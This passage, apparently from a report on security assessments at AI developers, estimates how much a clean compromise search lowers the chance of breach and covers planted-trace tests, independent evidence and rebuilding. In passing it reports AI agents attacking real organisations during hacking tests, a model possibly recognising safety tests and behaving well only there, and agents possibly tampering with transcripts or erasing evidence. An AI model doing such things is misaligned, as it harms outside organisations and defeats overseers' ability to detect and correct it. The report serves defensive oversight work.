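p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The table applies the formula to weaker searches. The last column uses a prior of 50%, which might suit a developer that has just had a breach.

| Search | Share of intrusions found | Chance of compromise after a clean result, from a 10% prior | The same, from a 50% prior |
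|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the whole environment | 70% | 3.4% | 24% |
| Evidence for 60% of the environment | 42% | 6.4% | 38% |
| Whole environment, but a careful intruder | 30% | 7.6% | 42% |
| 60% of the environment and a careful intruder | 18% | 8.8% | 46% |

In the bottom row, the search has hardly changed the odds, although the assessors could truthfully report "no evidence of compromise" in every row.

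Multiplying 60% by 70% to get 42% assumes that an intruder is equally likely to be anywhere and leaves traces in only one place. An intruder who moves around leaves traces in several places and is easier to find. But one who knows which machines keep no logs can stay on them, and the search may then find almost nothing.

Raising the false alarm rate from 5% to 20% only increases the chance of a breach after a clean result from 3.4% to 4.0%. The rate matters much more when the search finds something. In the first example, 70 of the 115 alarms are real, or 61%, so an alarm should count as a suspected compromise until somebody investigates it.

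A developer should also make the calculation separately for outsiders, insiders and its own agents. Assessors who are very good at finding malware may have little chance of noticing an employee who misuses a valid password.

### Where the prior could come from

The most relevant published figure comes from Positive Technologies' earlier report on its work from 2021 to September 2023. The company found traces of advanced attack groups in 25% of its retrospective searches, which look through old records for any sign of compromise. These groups had often been inside for six months to a year.

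That figure rests on little data. Retrospective searches made up 18% of just over 100 projects, so 25% is about five of roughly 20 searches, and the 95% interval runs from about 11% to 47%. The clients were all in Russia and neighbouring countries and had chosen to pay for a search, and some probably had a reason to worry.

The share of searches that find something also differs from the prior, because it leaves out intruders the searchers missed and may include false alarms. If h is that share, the prior is (h − f) / (d − f). With the same illustrative rates as before, an h of 25% implies a prior of about 31%, and a clean result would still leave a 12% chance of compromise.

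Later figures from the same vendor are higher but less useful, because they combine assessments with incident response, where the client usually already knows that something is wrong. Avezova, an analyst at Positive Technologies, reports that 39% of the companies the firm worked for between late 2023 and autumn 2024 had traces of known advanced groups. For the following year, the firm's report gives 49% in its summary and 43% in its body. Assessments were only 10% of the projects in the first period and 20% in the second.

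Kaspersky's figures can't supply a prior because they describe the incidents its assessors found, not the share of assessments that found one. They do suggest that the reason for a search matters. In searches that followed a known incident, 41% of findings were high-severity, compared with 28% in general audits. Kaspersky, which sells these assessments, takes the difference as support for doing them regularly. The difference could also arise because companies with weak security are more likely to have had an incident.

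There are other reasons to start from a higher prior after a breach. Security Intelligence, citing Mandiant's 2018 figures, reports that 49% of monitoring customers that had cleaned up after a large attack had another within a year, from the same group or one with similar motives. Some of these will have been new break-ins, so the figure doesn't measure how often the first intruder had stayed. There may also be more than one intruder. Avezova reports that clients who called for help after a destructive attack often turned out to have had spies in their network before the period under investigation.

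Nobody appears to have published a comparable rate for AI developers. For any company running advanced hacking tests in early 2026, 10% would have been too low a prior probability of compromise by its own agents, because a fault in one vendor's tests affected four developers.

### Measuring how much a search finds

The detection rate is even harder to find, because undetected intrusions can't be counted. Mandiant publishes the share of intrusions that victims notice before anyone else does, but that figure is no substitute, because it leaves out every intrusion that was never discovered.

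How much a clean result is worth depends partly on the search method, and a reader can roughly adjust for this. Kaspersky's analysts found 20% of the incidents manually. If a purely automated search would have missed all of those, then automating a search that would otherwise find 70% of intrusions would reduce that to 56%, and the chance of compromise after a clean result would be 4.9% instead of 3.4%.

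A developer can get its own figure from a planted-trace test. A small test team places harmless traces of an intrusion in the environment, and the assessors search without knowing what or where the traces are. The team might create an administrator account that nobody approved, leave a message in a folder on the package mirror, read an unusual number of dummy secrets, and insert a forbidden connection into an agent's transcript and the matching network log. It should also plant some traces on machines with poor logs and some near the start of the look-back period, since a search is most likely to miss those.

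If the assessors find 28 of 40 traces, their detection rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 55% to 82%. If the prior probability of compromise was 10%, a clean result would then lower it to between about 2% and 5%. Finding 7 of 10 traces gives the same detection rate, but the interval widens to about 40% to 89%. A breakdown by type is often more useful than the total because it can show assessors what to fix before they search again, such as when they find every strange account but none of the messages between agents.

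Planted traces could be confused with those of a real attacker. Kaspersky's assessors had similar trouble in 12% of cases, where they struggled to tell an attacker's traces from the leftovers of an authorised penetration test. One person outside the search team should therefore hold a complete list of the planted traces, confirm on request whether a hit is on it, and make sure that every trace is removed afterwards. Otherwise an assessor may dismiss a real intruder as part of the test. The results also depend on the skill of the test team. Spies who delete their traces will be harder to find than testers who leave theirs in place, so the measured detection rate is best treated as an upper limit for the most capable attackers.

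No AI developer appears to have published a full exercise of this kind. Anthropic did something similar on a very small scale when it tested its monitoring on the incidents in which its models had attacked real organisations. The classifiers that block dangerous autonomous actions in its coding product would have stopped two of the three main incidents. With only three incidents, the true share they would stop could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 94%.

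Developers that can't afford a full exercise can copy CISA's test login. Somebody performs one known action, such as moving between two workstations with a shared password, and the assessors check whether it appears in the central logs. If it doesn't, a search of those logs would also miss an intruder who did the same.

### Why a second reviewer needs separate evidence

After the first search in the example, 30 intrusions remain among 885 clean results. Suppose a second reviewer with independent evidence also finds 70% of intrusions and raises false alarms at the same rate. Nine intrusions then remain among the developers that both reviewers clear, and the chance that a cleared developer has been compromised falls from 3.4% to 1.1%.

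A reviewer who rereads the same logs can do much less. Suppose that 24 of the 30 missed intrusions left no trace in those logs. Even a perfect second reading would find only the other six, and the chance of compromise would still be just under 3%.

In one of Kaspersky's cases, malware called PurpleFox was running in the memory of a client's machines, but memory inspection was switched off in the client's security software. An outside monitoring company was collecting the client's logs, which contained no alerts about activity in memory, so another firm could have reread them repeatedly without finding the malware. Kaspersky's assessors found it by scanning the memory itself.

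Separate evidence can also make a finding of no compromise more convincing. Positive Technologies describes attackers who published data they claimed to have stolen from a company. The structure of the data matched none of the company's known systems, and a search found no evidence of a break-in. The mismatch supports that finding without relying on the company's logs, although it can't rule out a different intrusion.

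For an AI developer, separate evidence could be the cloud provider's records, a vendor's network logs, or the logs of companies that the developer's agents contacted. Different evidence is more valuable than a different firm, because two firms that rely on the same log store will both miss anything that isn't in it. LastPass had expert outside help when it wrongly concluded that it had contained its breach.

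A second reader of the same material can still usefully challenge the first reviewer's judgment. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work, using an unredacted copy of the company's report. METR's main disagreement was over sensitivity, or how well Anthropic's tests would detect misaligned behaviour if it existed. It saw a risk that the model had recognised some tests as tests, which would make good behaviour in them less reassuring. In a compromise assessment, a similar objection could persuade a reader that a search finds 30% of intrusions rather than 70%. The estimated chance of compromise after a clean result would then rise from 3.4% to 7.6%, with no new trace found.

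Reviewers can also ask whether a serious compromise would have left smaller signs. METR did this with the small false entries in OpenAI's transcripts. It reasoned that agents capable of erasing all evidence would probably have made some moderately ambitious attempts first. It had seen none, though it could not rule out successful tampering. The same reasoning applies to stolen weights, because most thieves would first have to explore the storage and test their access. The argument is weaker for an insider who already knows where the files are.

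### When to repeat, widen or rebuild

A clean result applies to the period the evidence covers, so it becomes less informative about the present as time passes. Suppose a new intruder has a 1% chance of getting in each month. Six months after a search that left a 3.4% chance of compromise, the chance has risen to about 9%. A developer should repeat the search on a schedule, and sooner if investigators elsewhere publish new indicators that could appear in the developer's old logs. Repeating it the next day with the same method and the same logs would achieve very little.

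Widening the search is the better choice when there are gaps in its coverage. The main reasons to widen it are an unexplained hit that leads to an unsearched system, a planted trace that the assessors missed, or missing evidence for a system that can read or change weights. In one Kaspersky project, assessors found a web shell (a script that lets an attacker control a web server) inside a backup archive on an ordinary file server. It was not running and could easily have been mistaken for an old leftover, but the backup came from another server, which was switched off during the assessment. When analysts examined that server, they learned that the intruder had set the same administrator password on most of the company's Windows servers.

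Sometimes the evidence is gone and a wider search won't help, so the developer has to decide whether to rebuild a system without proof that anyone broke into it. If rebuilding would certainly remove an intruder, it is worth doing when the chance of compromise multiplied by the likely loss exceeds the cost. If the chance of compromise is 6.4%, the loss would have to be about 16 times the cost of rebuilding, and at 3.4% about 30 times. A package server takes hours to rebuild and may give an intruder a way to reach unreleased weights, so even a small suspicion justifies the work. A research cluster costs far more to take out of service, so the developer would want stronger evidence or a known period of exposure before rebuilding it. Replacing keys is usually cheap enough to do in either case.

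A rebuild can also restore the intruder's access. Of the web shells that Kaspersky found in 2025, 40% were in backups. On one client's web server, a scheduled task downloaded a new copy of the web shell from the internet, so deleting the file would not have helped. The developer should rebuild from source code and clean installation files where it can, and have assessors search any backup before restoring it.

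### How to judge a report

Board members and regulators rarely see the logs, but they can ask what the assessors were able to see, how they chose the records, and how they would know if some were missing. The answers are more useful than the size of the search, which is a poor guide to how reliable a finding is, as Anthropic's first review of its hacking tests showed.

| Point to check | What to ask | What should cause concern |
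|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which systems, accounts and vendors did the assessors search, and who chose them? Were they looking for outsiders, insiders and agents? | The company chose the scope alone, or the report covers one incident but the summary refers to the whole company |
| Look-back period | What are the first and last dates, and why those? | The period starts when the logs happen to start, or when the company first noticed a problem |
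| Coverage | For what share of systems and days did usable records exist? How did the assessors check the inventory? | There is no figure, or the figure counts only the machines on the company's own list |
| Method | Did people investigate, or did software only sweep for known indicators? How many planted traces did the assessors find? | Nobody has tested the search, or a second reviewer used only the first reviewer's logs |
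| Unresolved hits | How many hits remain unexplained, on which systems, and what would settle them? | The report lists none after a search of a large research environment |
| Who could edit the text | Who read the drafts, what did they change, and could the company remove anything without disclosing it? | Only the company's summary is public, or the assessors may not comment on it |
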